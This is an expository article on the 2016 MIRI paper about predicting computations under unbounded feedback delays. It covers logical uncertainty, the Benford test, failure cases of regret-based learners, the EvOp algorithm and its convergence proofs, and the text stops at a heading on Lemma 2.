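# "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016)

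## The problem of predicting computations too large to run

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies how to predict the results of computations that are too large to run, using only the results of smaller ones. Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, released the paper in April 2016. In the paper's example, someone who has watched many runs of a physics simulator in small environments wants to predict where a ball will end up in an environment too big to simulate. Larger computations take longer to finish, so the wait between making a prediction and learning whether it was right grows without limit.

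Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor showed that the usual measure of a predictor, its average regret (roughly, how much worse it has done per prediction than the best available rival), is unreliable when delays are unbounded. They gave an algorithm, EvOp, that still converges to optimal predictions if one of the rules it consults is optimal, though they call their guarantees on its speed "very, very weak". Five months later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) set out a more general theory that came from the same line of work.

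### Logical uncertainty

Nobody has the computing power to find the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Yet the digit's value follows from the definition of π, so nothing about it is random, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had the resources to work out. Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in the abstract that appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), give the example of knowing a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs.

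This situation is common. In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares imagines an agent choosing between two sorting methods for a particular dataset. Running both to see which is faster would defeat the purpose of choosing between them, but what the agent knows about the methods in general should help it predict the answer.

Standard probability theory does not allow this. The usual requirement on a set of probabilities for sentences is coherence, which Yuan states as three rules. A trivially true sentence gets probability 1. Logically equivalent sentences get the same probability. For any sentences A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). If the axioms of arithmetic are taken as certain, any sentence provable from them is equivalent to a trivial truth, so the first two rules give it probability 1. Substituting a trivial truth for A in the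 third rule gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1, so any disprovable sentence has probability 0. A calculation that finishes, however long it takes, amounts to a proof of its result. Coherence therefore requires "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" to have probability 0 or 1 from the start, and does not allow a reasoner to assign it 1/10.

Strictly, this holds for coherent distributions and not for every use of probability, as one reviewer pointed out in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), a set of expert opinions that Open Philanthropy collected while deciding whether to fund MIRI. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, accepted the point but thought it changed little. One can label one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave the two unrelated, but the resulting distribution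 doesn't help with reasoning about logic. Some part of coherence has to be given up, and the hard part is saying what should replace it.

### A string with two halves

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the task with two strings of bits. The first records which programs eventually halt, and no algorithm can get every bit of it right. In the second, the nth bit is 1 exactly when the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7. A forecaster soon lacks the computing power to calculate these digits, since each is ten times further out than the last, but it can do quite well by assigning a 10% chance to a 1 every time.

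If the two sequences are interleaved, a good predictor should notice the regularity in the π half, give a probability close to 0 or 1 whenever it has had time to compute the digit, and give roughly 10% otherwise. The halting half has no such target. Some stretches will defeat any predictor, but others may be perfectly regular (programs whose first instruction is to stop, for example), and the predictor should find those and do well on them. A single frequency for the whole string would be useless on both halves, so the predictor's main task is to find out which bits belong together.

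### From one sentence to a sequence of sentences

Garrabrant had been working on the π half for some time, and part of the difficulty was finding a property worth proving. Several earlier proposals ran a program forever on a fixed sentence and considered the limit of the probabilities it assigned. For a provable sentence, that limit is not very informative, because a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually assign the sentence probability 1, however bad its earlier probabilities were.

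MIRI's *New paper* reproduces the introduction to a 2015 series of posts in which Garrabrant changed the problem so that the machine gets harder questions as it gets more time to compute, and the aim is to study the limit of its answers. For example, the machine could be asked, for each n, for the probability that a certain digit of π is a 5, with the digit's position growing so fast with n that the machine never has time to compute it. The question is then whether its answers approach 1/10. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an informal version: if questions of a certain class have been true 25% of the time, a quick answer to one of them should be near 0.25, even though the probability of each will go to 0 or 1 in the long run.

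Their test case comes from Benford's law, the observation that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers the leading digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d). For a leading 1 that is log10(2), or about 30.1%. The powers of 3 provably obey the law. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their co-authors picked out a very fast-growing sequence of such powers, written 3↑ⁿ3 with n arrows. One arrow gives 3³, which is 27. Two arrows give 3 to the 27th power, about 7.6 trillion. Three give a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it, and they doubted that anyone would ever know its first digit. A machine passes the Benford test if, running within a set time limit, it gives "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" a probability that converges to log10(2) as n grows. (The test presumes that this thinned-out sequence still obeys Benford's law, which they thought likely but had not proved.)

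Anyone can pass by writing 0.30103 into the program. To rule that out, Garrabrant and colleagues generalised the test to every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin, which meant saying what "looks like" means for facts that are already settled. They define an irreducible pattern with probability p as an infinite set of sentences, each of them provable or disprovable, with two features. A program can quickly tell which sentences are in the set. And no quick selection rule can pick out a subset in which the share of provable sentences strays too far from p. For a rule W that takes K(W) bits to write down, the share among the first m sentences it selects must stay within

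c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. The shape of this bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far the running average of real coin tosses wanders, and a real coin of bias p would almost surely satisfy it for some c. Longer rules get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will fit by luck.

The 2015 algorithm assigns a probability to a sentence by searching for a reference class. To score a candidate probability P, it considers short programs X that describe a class containing the sentence, and short programs Y that select part of such a class. The penalty for each pair is either the length of X or the gap between P and the frequency observed in that part (scaled by the amount of data and the length of Y), whichever is larger. For each Y, the algorithm takes the lowest penalty that any X gives. The score of P is the highest of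 these penalties, and the algorithm outputs the P with the lowest score. Along any irreducible pattern with probability p, its output provably converges to p. This result covers a great deal of mathematics, since the sentences can be about anything expressible in standard set theory. But the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and it does not enforce logical relations between sentences, such as the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should sum to 1.

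Garrabrant (2015) reported in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that an earlier design, modelled on Solomonoff induction, a classic scheme that favours short programs, had failed the test. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant calls the design that passed "really hacky and ugly". A cleaner version followed in November 2015, using "sleeping experts", which are hypotheses that can give no probability on days when they don't apply. In January 2016 Garrabrant found a way to pass a stronger version of the test using a lemma that Taylor had proved for another purpose, and they began to write it up.

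### The 2016 model

The 2015 algorithm dealt with actual mathematical facts, but it needed a custom definition of what counts as coin-like. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor made the outcomes random instead, because nobody has a good account of the "correct" probability for a digit of π. The digit is fixed, and it is hard to say in what sense a forecaster lacks information about something it knows how to compute. If a random process generates the outcomes, the correct probability is the chance of the outcome under that process, given what the forecaster has observed. This let them focus on how to pick out the predictable subsequences when feedback comes later and later.

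The model has an infinite sequence of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … and an infinite sequence of observations o₁, o₂, o₃, …. Each observation is a finite set of pairs (n, x), where a pair means that the nth outcome was x. For example, o₇ might be {(2, heads), (5, tails)}, and o₈ might be empty. The true environment P is a joint probability distribution over all the outcomes and observations, and the only constraint is that every pair in an observation gives the correct outcome. Outcomes can depend on one another in any way. The delay before an outcome is observed can be any length, and some outcomes may never be observed.

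In reply to the reviewers, Soares described the picture behind this problem. All programs are numbered and run side by side, each getting more and more time, and their results are announced as they arrive. For example, the announcement at time 10^19 might be that program 37 has halted with output 1. The learner watches the announcements and tries to predict the results of programs further down the list. If a program never halts, the learner never observes its outcome.

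Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor wrote that all but a few earlier studies of learning from delayed feedback had assumed a fixed limit on the delay. One of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers replied that a 2013 theorem by Joulani, György and Szepesvári already covers unbounded delays, provided that the delays up to time t grow more slowly than t. That is a fair correction to their account of earlier work, but large computations easily violate the condition. For example, with known methods, computing the 10^n-th digit of π takes at least about ten times as long each time n increases by one.

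A forecaster is a rule that takes the observations so far and either predicts the next outcome or abstains. Abstaining is useful on strings like the interleaved one, where a forecaster that specializes in π can predict the bits about π and abstain on the rest. The learner draws on a set F of forecasters, at least one of which never abstains. The same reviewer doubted that this could work, because the learner gets no description of the computation it is predicting and so could tell one kind from another only by its position in the sequence. Soares agreed that prediction in this setting is very difficult, but noted that the learner does see each machine's number, when it halted and what it output. In the interleaved string, position is enough to tell the two kinds apart, because every second bit is about π.

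A subsequence is a selection of the outcomes, in order, defined formally as an increasing list of positions. Total scores mean little when two forecasters abstain in different places, so Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor compare forecasters only on subsequences where both predict every item.

Scores come from a loss function, the penalty for predicting y when the outcome is x. With squared error, a forecaster that gives heads a probability p loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The theory needs the loss to have two properties:

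- It must be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the prediction changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple κ of that change. The slope of squared error is never steeper than 2 between 0 and 1, so κ = 2 will do.
- It must be strongly convex, meaning that the loss curve lies above each of its tangent lines by at least ρ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, for some fixed ρ > 0. Squared error lies above its tangents by exactly the squared distance, so ρ = 2.

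Strong convexity guarantees a single best prediction and a definite increase in expected loss for departing from it. If the true chance of heads is q, the expected squared error of forecasting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable and the second is the extra loss from forecasting p instead of q, so the best forecast is q. When the chance is 10%, forecasting 10% gives an expected loss of 0.09 and forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is convex but not strongly convex. Under that loss, every forecast from 0 to 1 on a fair coin has the same expected loss of 1/2, so no amount of data on losses would distinguish a forecaster who always gives 50% from one who always gives 100%.

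The regret of a forecaster f over the first n items of a subsequence s is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in F that predicts on all of s. A forecaster is consistent if its expected regret divided by n goes to zero as n grows, even if its total loss always stays above the best forecaster's.

The definition of expected regret compares a forecast's loss with that of the best rival in hindsight, then averages the difference over the possible outcomes. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once and F contains the forecasts 0, 1/2 and 1. The forecast 1/2 loses 1/4 whichever way the coin lands, while one of the two extreme forecasts loses nothing. So 1/2 has an expected regret of 1/4, although no forecast has a lower expected loss. Another of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected that the usual definition for random environments compares expected losses, and by that definition 1/2 has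 no regret.

The last definition, Bayes-optimality, is the standard the paper uses. A forecaster is Bayes-optimal if everything it predicts is almost surely revealed in the end, and if each of its predictions minimises the expected loss under P, given the observations so far. For example, if the π string were replaced by a random one in which each bit is 1 with probability 1/10, independently of the rest, a Bayes-optimal forecaster under squared error would predict 10% for any bit still unknown, and 0 or 1 for any bit that an observation has revealed.

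The condition that answers must eventually arrive matters because outcomes without answers can make a predictor go wrong. *Benford Test with Gaps*, a post from the earlier project, gives an example. A third of the sentences in a pattern are true, a third false and a third undecidable, in no discernible order. Ideally, a predictor would converge to 1/2, the share of truths among the sentences that have an answer. But suppose the undecidable ones are constructed so that the nth becomes true once the predictor has gone below 3/5 at least n times. If the predictor converges to 1/2, all of them become true, and the right answer is 2/3. If it stays above 3/5 from some point on, nearly all of them remain undecidable, and the right answer is 1/2.

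Bayes-optimality is a strong requirement because a Bayes-optimal forecaster must make the best prediction possible, not merely the best in F. Garrabrant and colleagues use it instead of consistency, which is impossible in general. They call an algorithm eventually optimal if it converges to optimal predictions on every subsequence where some forecaster in F is Bayes-optimal. The definition does not constrain the algorithm's predictions where F has no such forecaster.

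## Two sequences that defeat ordinary scoring

A natural way to predict outcomes that arrive late is to score many forecasters on the outcomes seen so far and follow those that did best. Garrabrant's group tried this before the 2016 paper, and two artificial sequences show how it fails. In one, programs raise their scores by making their guesses agree. In the other, a forecaster raises its score by betting the same way on a thousand copies of a single coin toss.

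### Programs that copy their own guesses

The 2015 learner modelled on Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits E(1), E(2), E(3), …, each the result of a computation. To predict bit N, it runs E for as long as its time limit allows and gets the first n bits, where n is much smaller than N. It then draws programs at random, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly gets all n bits right, and it returns that program's output for bit N. The programs can toss coins, and the learner's probability that bit N is 1 is the chance that this procedure outputs 1.

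Garrabrant explained the flawed argument that made this look sound. Suppose one program gives the wrong odds on some class of coin-like bits, and a second program gives the right odds there but is otherwise identical. The second program should be just as likely to get the other bits right and more likely to get these ones right. Its advantage grows without limit as bits come in, so it eventually outweighs the penalty for the extra code. The argument fails because the learner selects programs for getting every bit right together, and a program can improve its chances of that by making one answer depend on another.

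In July 2015 Garrabrant gave a concrete example. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute and that, to anything faster, looks like the toss of a coin with a 1/3 chance of a 1. The sequence is

- E(2k) = f(2k) at even positions, and
- E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k) at odd positions,

where the XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A program gets about N² steps to predict bit N, which is too few to compute f(N) once N is large. At even positions it should therefore give a 1 probability 1/3. At odd positions there are two ways to get a 1, and their probabilities add up to (1/3)(2/3) + (2/3)(1/3) = 4/9.

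When k = 3, position 7 holds f(7) XOR f(1000), and position 1000 holds f(1000) alone. At position 7 a program has 49 steps and f(7) takes 128, so the best it can do is assign probability 4/9 to the bit being 1. At position 1000 it has a million steps, enough to compute f(7) and look up its own guess at position 7. But f(1000) takes 2^1000 steps, so the program still can't compute the bit at either position.

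If f(7) is 0, bits 7 and 1000 are equal. A program that guessed 1 at position 7 will survive only if bit 7 turns out to be 1, in which case bit 1000 is also 1, so it loses nothing by repeating its guess. If f(7) is 1, the two bits are opposite, and it should reverse its guess. Either way, it risks elimination once per pair, while a program that makes a fresh guess at the second bit risks it twice. The fresh guess, with its 1/3 chance of a 1, is right at most two-thirds of the time, so after many such pairs the programs that guess afresh have almost no chance of surviving compared with those that copy or negate.

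The learner therefore assigns a probability of about 4/9 to a 1 at position 10^k when f(2k+1) is 0, and about 5/9 when it is 1. The right answer is 1/3 in both cases, because the guess at position 2k+1 contains no information about f(10^k). The error depends on the delay, because if bit 7 had arrived before position 1000, a program could have deduced f(1000) from it, and making the two answers agree would have been correct.

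A commenter on the post describing the learner said the problem was that the selection rule rewards a high joint score, when the goal is a high score on each kind of question. Garrabrant suspected that any learner that samples programs by length and number of correct answers would fail the Benford test for this reason, but had not written up a proof.

A partial remedy is for forecasters to state probabilities and for each prediction to be scored separately, as in the 2016 model. A forecaster who gives 4/9 when the correct probability is 1/3 then adds (4/9 − 1/3)² = 1/81 to their expected squared error, and gets no credit for agreeing with an earlier guess. But this remedy does not help when many of the outcomes are the same event.

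### A coin predicted a thousand times

The follow-up post, *second failure of inductive learning with a delay in feedback*, describes a sequence that repeats each hard-to-compute bit over a run of positions. Here f looks like a fair coin until there is time to compute it, and E(n) = f(k), where k is the largest square number up to n. A learner short of time should converge to 1/2. A program G instead predicts 2/3 when k is the square of one of the huge numbers 3↑ᵐ3, and 1/2 otherwise. The first run on which G predicts 2/3 has 55 positions, and the next has about 15 trillion. If the bit in the longer run is a 1, G's gain there outweighs any earlier loss. A later, far longer run can put G behind, and another can put it ahead again. G is never consistently better than 1/2, but it is ahead infinitely often, by ever larger amounts. According to the post, every algorithm that the group had considered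 failed on this sequence, including the one that had passed the Benford test.

Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a simpler environment with real randomness, a sequence of fair coin tosses. The forecasters predict the first coin once before seeing it, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and the k-th 10^(k−1) times. No observation gives any information about the current coin, so the forecaster that always gives heads probability 0.5 is Bayes-optimal. The set F also contains a heads gambler, which always gives heads probability 1, and a tails gambler, which always gives heads probability 0.

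After four coins, the forecasters have made 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 predictions. Under squared error, the 0.5 forecaster loses 1/4 on each, or 277.75 in total. If the fourth coin lands heads, the heads gambler loses nothing on that coin's 1,000 copies and at most 111 on the earlier predictions.

| Total loss after four coins | Fourth coin heads | Fourth coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 277.75 | 277.75 |
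| Heads gambler | 0 to 111 | 1,000 to 1,111 |
| Tails gambler | 1,000 to 1,111 | 0 to 111 |

Each gambler has an average loss of 555.5, twice that of the 0.5 forecaster. But one gambler is far ahead at the end of every coin, and which one depends almost entirely on the latest toss.

This is a serious problem for a learner that judges forecasters by total loss. A standard method averages the forecasters' predictions, with weights that fall exponentially as losses accumulate. Suppose a forecaster's weight shrinks by a factor of e for every ten units of loss. If the fourth coin lands heads, the heads gambler's total loss is then at least 166.75 lower than the 0.5 forecaster's, which gives it more than 17 million times the weight. The learner will therefore predict a probability very close to 1 for all 10,000 copies of the fifth coin, at an expected loss of about 5,000, compared with 2,500 for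 predicting 0.5.

### Why no forecaster can be consistent

No method, including a cleverer way of combining forecasters, can bring average regret to zero in this environment. Let N be the number of predictions made by the end of the k-th coin.

1. Every prediction of a coin comes before any information about it, so its expected loss is at least 1/4. Over N predictions, any forecaster's expected loss is at least N/4.
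2. One of the two gamblers is right about the k-th coin. It can lose only on the earlier coins, which account for less than N/10 of the predictions. So the better gambler's loss is always below N/10 (for k = 4, at most 111 out of 1,111).
3. Regret compares a forecaster with the best member of F in hindsight, so its expected value is at least N/4 − N/10 = 0.15N.

Expected average regret is thus at least 0.15 at the end of every coin, and it cannot converge to zero.

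Garrabrant and colleagues argue instead from individual sequences. A forecaster can avoid high regret against both gamblers only by leaning towards the true side of every coin, and with probability 1 it will get infinitely many coins wrong. They put the resulting regret at 15% or more of the maximum possible loss. That figure is slightly too high if the forecaster happened to be right about all the earlier coins, since the argument then guarantees only 12.5%, but the conclusion still holds.

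The impossibility depends on choosing the best rival in hindsight, and would disappear under the definition that one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers preferred. But switching definitions would only change how an outsider grades the learner. The learner still has to choose between forecasters using the losses that actually occurred, and those favour a gambler after every coin.

The environment is contrived, but Garrabrant and colleagues expected forecasters to face something like it when predicting real computations. In their example, the coins are chaotic subsystems in a physics simulation, and larger environments contain many correlated copies of them. A forecaster that makes a bold prediction about such a subsystem will win or lose on all the copies at once.

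### Giving later outcomes less weight

One obvious fix is a learning rate that decays over time. Suppose the loss on the n-th outcome gets weight 1/(10n). The weights over a run then add up to about one tenth of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the run's last position to its first. In the repeated-coin environment that ratio is about 10 for every coin, so each coin gets a total weight of about 0.23, however many copies it has. The gamblers then win on some coins and lose on others at equal stakes, and the 0.5 forecaster accumulates less weighted loss than they do.

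This works only because the weights happen to suit the lengths of the runs. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a variant that repeats the k-th coin 10^(10^k) times. The logarithm of the run length now grows tenfold with each coin, and so does the coin's total weight, which is about 0.2 × 10^k. The latest coin again carries about nine tenths of all the weight so far, so the gamblers face the original problem again.

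Weights whose sum grows more slowly, such as 1/(n log n), would work for this variant but fail with even longer runs. Every fixed schedule fails on some sequence. If the weights add up to infinity, the next run can always be long enough to outweigh everything before it. If they add up to a finite number, outcomes after some point hardly count, and a gambler who was lucky early on may stay ahead forever.

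*No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies which delays decaying weights can handle in a related problem, where an adversary sets the costs and the learner sees only the cost of its own action. When delays grow in proportion to the time t, every algorithm has regret proportional to the number of rounds. But with suitable decaying weights, the average weighted regret of two standard algorithms goes to zero for delays up to about t log t, and slightly beyond. The original repeated coin falls within that range, since a prediction at the start of a run waits about 9t rounds. The variant falls outside it, since the wait is about t^10 rounds.

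Garrabrant and colleagues dismissed fitting a rate to each environment as "an ad-hockery tantamount to hardcoding the optimal forecaster". That seems a little harsh, because the weights used by Bistritz and colleagues depend only on how fast the delays grow, not on the correct predictions. But someone predicting arbitrary programs does not know how fast the delays grow, and no computable function bounds how long programs take to halt.

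### What is known about regret under delay

Other research on delayed feedback includes many positive results about regret, some with no limit on the delays. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay multiplies regret when an adversary picks the outcomes but only adds to it in stochastic problems. The repeated coin is random, but a thousand copies of one toss are not a thousand independent draws, so for a learner they are closer to the adversarial case.

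Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, let an adversary choose the delays as well. They proved that two standard algorithms have regret of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays, counting an outcome revealed before the next prediction as a delay of 1. They measure regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the two gamblers are fixed choices (always 1 and always 0), so the bound might appear to contradict the impossibility result.

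It doesn't, because D is very large here. In a run of L predictions, the answer to the first arrives after L rounds and the answer to the last after one, so the delays add up to L(L + 1)/2. After four coins D is 1 + 55 + 5,050 + 500,500 = 505,606, and its square root is about 711, or 0.64 per prediction. That ratio barely changes with later coins, because D grows like 0.41N². A bound proportional to N cannot show that average regret goes to zero, and it is consistent with an average regret of 0.15.

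One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers pointed out that regret bounds can still work when delays are unbounded but grow more slowly than t, and the same formula supports this. If the delay at time t is about √t, for example, then D grows like N^1.5, so √D/N shrinks to zero.

Newer bounds use strong convexity, a property of squared error that allows much lower regret when feedback is immediate. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Asynchronous Online Optimization with Delays*, Bao, Wei and Wan (2025) proved a bound of order d log T over T rounds, where d is the longest delay, which the learner need not know in advance. For squared error on probabilities, their theorem gives a bound of 4d(1 + ln T). With d = 1,000 and T = 1,111, the bound is about 32,000, which is far more than the largest possible total loss of 1,111.

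Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, replaced the longest delay with the largest number of outcomes missing at any one time, written σ_max. Their bound is of order

min{σ_max ln T, √d_tot} + ln T,

where d_tot is the total delay, this time counting immediate feedback as zero. They assume nothing about the pattern of delays, which can be arbitrary and unknown to the learner. They do cut every delay off at the final round T, which costs nothing because later feedback could not affect any prediction. This is a real improvement when a few answers take very long, since a single missing outcome adds only 1 to σ_max. But in the repeated-coin environment, 999 of the first 1,111 outcomes are missing at once, and both terms inside the minimum grow at least as fast as N. Even the harsher of their two experimental settings was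 much milder than this: about a tenth of the outcomes stayed hidden until the end, and the rest arrived within five rounds.

*Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) has since obtained nearly the same rates with one algorithm that works without advance knowledge of whether the losses are strongly convex. Its bounds are still stated in terms of total delay and missing outcomes. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) derives the 2025 rates more simply. It also shows how a learner can skip rounds with exceptionally long delays, where each skipped round adds one unit of regret. That does not help with the coins either, because skipping the fourth one would add 1,000 units.

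Ryabchenko and colleagues point out that a 2002 argument about fixed delays implies lower bounds of order √(d_tot + T) for convex losses and (σ_max + 1) ln T for strongly convex ones. These leave little room for a better general-purpose bound. On the repeated coin, the gamblers keep average regret above 0.15 whatever the algorithm, so no improvement is possible there. To recognise the 0.5 forecaster, a learner needs a different way of comparing its experts.

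## How EvOp finds the optimal forecaster

The gamblers do well on the repeated coin because they can place the same bet thousands of times before the first outcome arrives. EvOp removes that advantage by testing forecasters on one prediction at a time. When two forecasters disagree, EvOp records both predictions and ignores the pair's later predictions until that outcome arrives. It then scores the two recorded predictions and moves on to a new disagreement, so each coin counts only once, however many copies of it there are.

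Garrabrant and colleagues call a subsequence independent if the forecasters see each outcome in it before they predict the next. The term is about timing, and the outcomes can still depend on one another statistically. (The idea reappears in *Logical Induction*, where Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use it to widen the range of sequences that count as pseudorandom, and refer readers to the EvOp paper for a discussion of why this is a good way to do it.)

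Spacing out the tests is easier when the delay is fixed. Weinberger and Ordentlich showed in 2002 that running experts on thinned-out sequences can improve the bounds in that case. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) uses the same spacing to compare two forecasters who predict, say, rain h days ahead. It splits the forecasts into h streams, each containing every h-th day, and measures the evidence in each stream separately, so every forecast is used. When delays grow without limit, no fixed spacing works, so EvOp keeps a single stream for each comparison and discards the other predictions.

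### From disagreements to scores

EvOp works from a numbered list of forecasters f₁, f₂, f₃, …, which can be infinite. In every round, it uses three functions to compute a score for each forecaster, then copies the forecaster with the lowest score.

The first, testseq(i, j, m), picks the predictions on which to compare fᵢ with fⱼ. It goes through the rounds in order until both forecasters make predictions and these differ by more than 1/m. It waits for an observation that reveals the outcome, adds that prediction to its list, and resumes the search in the next round. A larger m therefore includes smaller disagreements. The paper also allows m = 0, taking 1/0 to be infinite, which makes the list empty.

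The paper's printed listing has two slips. It outputs the round in which the answer arrived instead of the round of the prediction. It also lets a new disagreement replace one still waiting for its answer. If two forecasters disagreed in every round and each answer took at least two rounds, the printed version would never complete a test. The surrounding text and the proofs make the intended version clear.

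The second function, relscore(i, j, m), adds up the following quantity over the predictions that testseq picked:

(loss of fᵢ) − (loss of fⱼ) − ρε/(2m²).

Here ρ is the strong convexity constant of the loss function, and ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The last term gives a small advantage to fᵢ, the forecaster being examined.

The third, maxscore(i), is the largest value of

i − j − m + relscore(i, j, m)

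over all rivals j ≥ 1 and all thresholds m ≥ 0. A forecaster's score is thus its worst result against anyone. Subtracting j and m means that a rival far down the list, or one that differs only slightly, has to build up a larger lead before it does any damage. Adding i gives forecasters further down the list a worse starting score. In each round, EvOp copies the forecaster with the lowest maxscore among those that make a prediction in that round.

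Both searches end, even though each covers infinitely many possibilities. Comparing fᵢ with f₁ at m = 0 involves no tests and always gives i − 1, so maxscore(i) is at least i − 1. Relscore can't exceed the total loss of fᵢ on its tests so far, which is finite. Once j + m is greater than that loss plus 1, the comparison gives less than i − 1 and EvOp can ignore it. The lower bound on maxscore(i) also limits the search for the best forecaster. If EvOp has found one with a score of 5, it doesn't need to look beyond the sixth on the list.

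### The repeated coin again

Suppose the list for the repeated coin is the heads gambler (f₁), the tails gambler (f₂) and the forecaster that always gives 0.5 (f₃). The loss is squared error, so ρ = 2, and let ε = 1/2. Before any answers arrive, the three scores are 0, 1 and 2. EvOp therefore starts by copying the heads gambler, which has the lowest score only because it comes first in the list.

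The predictions of f₁ and f₃ are 0.5 apart, so m = 3 is the smallest threshold at which their disagreement counts. The handicap is then 1/18 per test. If a coin lands tails, f₁ loses 1 and f₃ loses 1/4, which raises f₁'s relscore by 3/4 − 1/18 = 25/36. If it lands heads, f₁'s relscore falls by 1/4 + 1/18 = 11/36. The average change is a rise of 7/36 per coin. After t coins, this comparison gives f₁ an average of

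1 − 3 − 3 + 7t/36 = −5 + 7t/36,

which passes f₃'s score of 2 after about 36 coins. The tails gambler starts with a score one point higher and passes 2 after about 31. By the end of the 36th coin the forecasters have made about 10^35 predictions.

These figures show typical behaviour. Luck tends to delay the switch, because any surplus of heads or tails helps one of the gamblers. With six more heads than tails, which is not unusual, the heads gambler would keep the lowest score until about the 52nd coin. Meanwhile, the score of f₃ hardly changes, and it would take 16 heads in a row at the start to push it above 2.

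The 36th coin counts the same as the first, so a gambler can't win back its losses with one lucky toss. The drawback is that EvOp learns from only 36 outcomes, although there were 10^35 predictions.

### Why the scores single out the right forecaster

Theorem 1, the paper's main result, is that EvOp is eventually optimal. If a Bayes-optimal forecaster in F makes a prediction for every item of an infinite subsequence s, then with probability 1 the difference between its loss on the n-th item and EvOp's goes to zero as n grows. EvOp doesn't need information about which forecaster is optimal or which outcomes belong to s, and the delays can grow at any rate.

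The proof is easiest to follow with squared error. Let q be the optimal forecast, y a rival's forecast, and x the outcome (1 or 0). A little algebra gives

(x − q)² − (x − y)² = 2(x − q)(y − q) − (y − q)².

The left side is the rival's gain over the optimal forecaster on one test. The first term on the right is due to chance, and its expected value is zero given everything observed so far, because q is the true probability of a 1. The second term is a penalty for disagreeing with the optimal forecaster, and it is the same whatever the outcome. For other loss functions, strong convexity guarantees that this penalty is at least ρ/2 times the squared distance between the forecasts.

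Independence lets the luck terms cancel. Each test is over before the forecasters make the next prediction, so the next luck term averages zero whatever the earlier results were. Without this spacing, the thousand copies of the fourth coin would have a thousand identical luck terms, which would add up.

#### Lemma 3: luck cannot keep up with its cost

A rival that disagrees more can win more by luck, but it also pays more. The Lipschitz condition limits each luck term to κ times the distance between the forecasts, while the cost grows with the square of that distance. Lemma 3, which Taylor proved, turns this into a bound. If each luck term has an average of at most zero and is never larger than a times the square root of its cost, then after any number of tests

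P(total luck − total cost ≥ λ) ≤ exp(−2λ/a²).

For squared error, a = 2, so the bound is exp(−λ/2). After any given number of tests, a gambler has less than a 0.7% chance of being 10 points ahead of the optimal forecaster.

The proof follows the standard one for Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability that a series of fair bets produces a large total gain or loss. It uses the exponential of b times (luck − penalty), with b = 2/a². With each further test, the luck multiplies the expected value by at most exp(bv), and the penalty v multiplies it by exp(−bv). These factors cancel, so the expected value never rises above 1. The result then follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds K with probability at most 1/K. Unlike Azuma's bound, this one doesn't weaken as the number of bets increases, because the rival incurs a penalty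 for every bet.

#### Lemma 1: an optimal forecaster's score stays bounded

Lemma 3 covers one rival after one fixed number of tests. Lemma 1 has to rule out large leads by every rival, at every threshold, at any time. Let f_z be a Bayes-optimal forecaster. For its relscore against fⱼ to reach Λ after t tests, fⱼ must be ahead by Λ plus t handicaps, and the probability of this is at most

exp(−b(Λ + tρε/(2m²))), where b = ρ/κ².

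This shrinks geometrically as t increases, so its sum over all t is finite. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, "the longer a contender waits to prove itself, the more it has to prove". Subtracting j and m in maxscore also keeps the sum finite across the infinitely many rivals and thresholds. A rival must reach λ + j + m to lift f_z's score by λ, and the sum of those probabilities over all j and m is finite and goes to zero as λ grows. So with probability 1, the score of f_z is bounded above.

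The printed proof mistakenly replaces m by 1 in a denominator here, which makes the bound too small for every m > 1. The lemma still holds because the correct factor grows only like m² while the penalty for m shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite.

The handicap is convenient but not essential. By Ville's inequality, a standard strengthening of Markov's inequality for processes of this kind, the probability that a rival is ever ahead by Λ is at most exp(−bΛ), so there is no need to sum over t.

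#### Lemma 2: a forecaster that keeps disagreeing drops out

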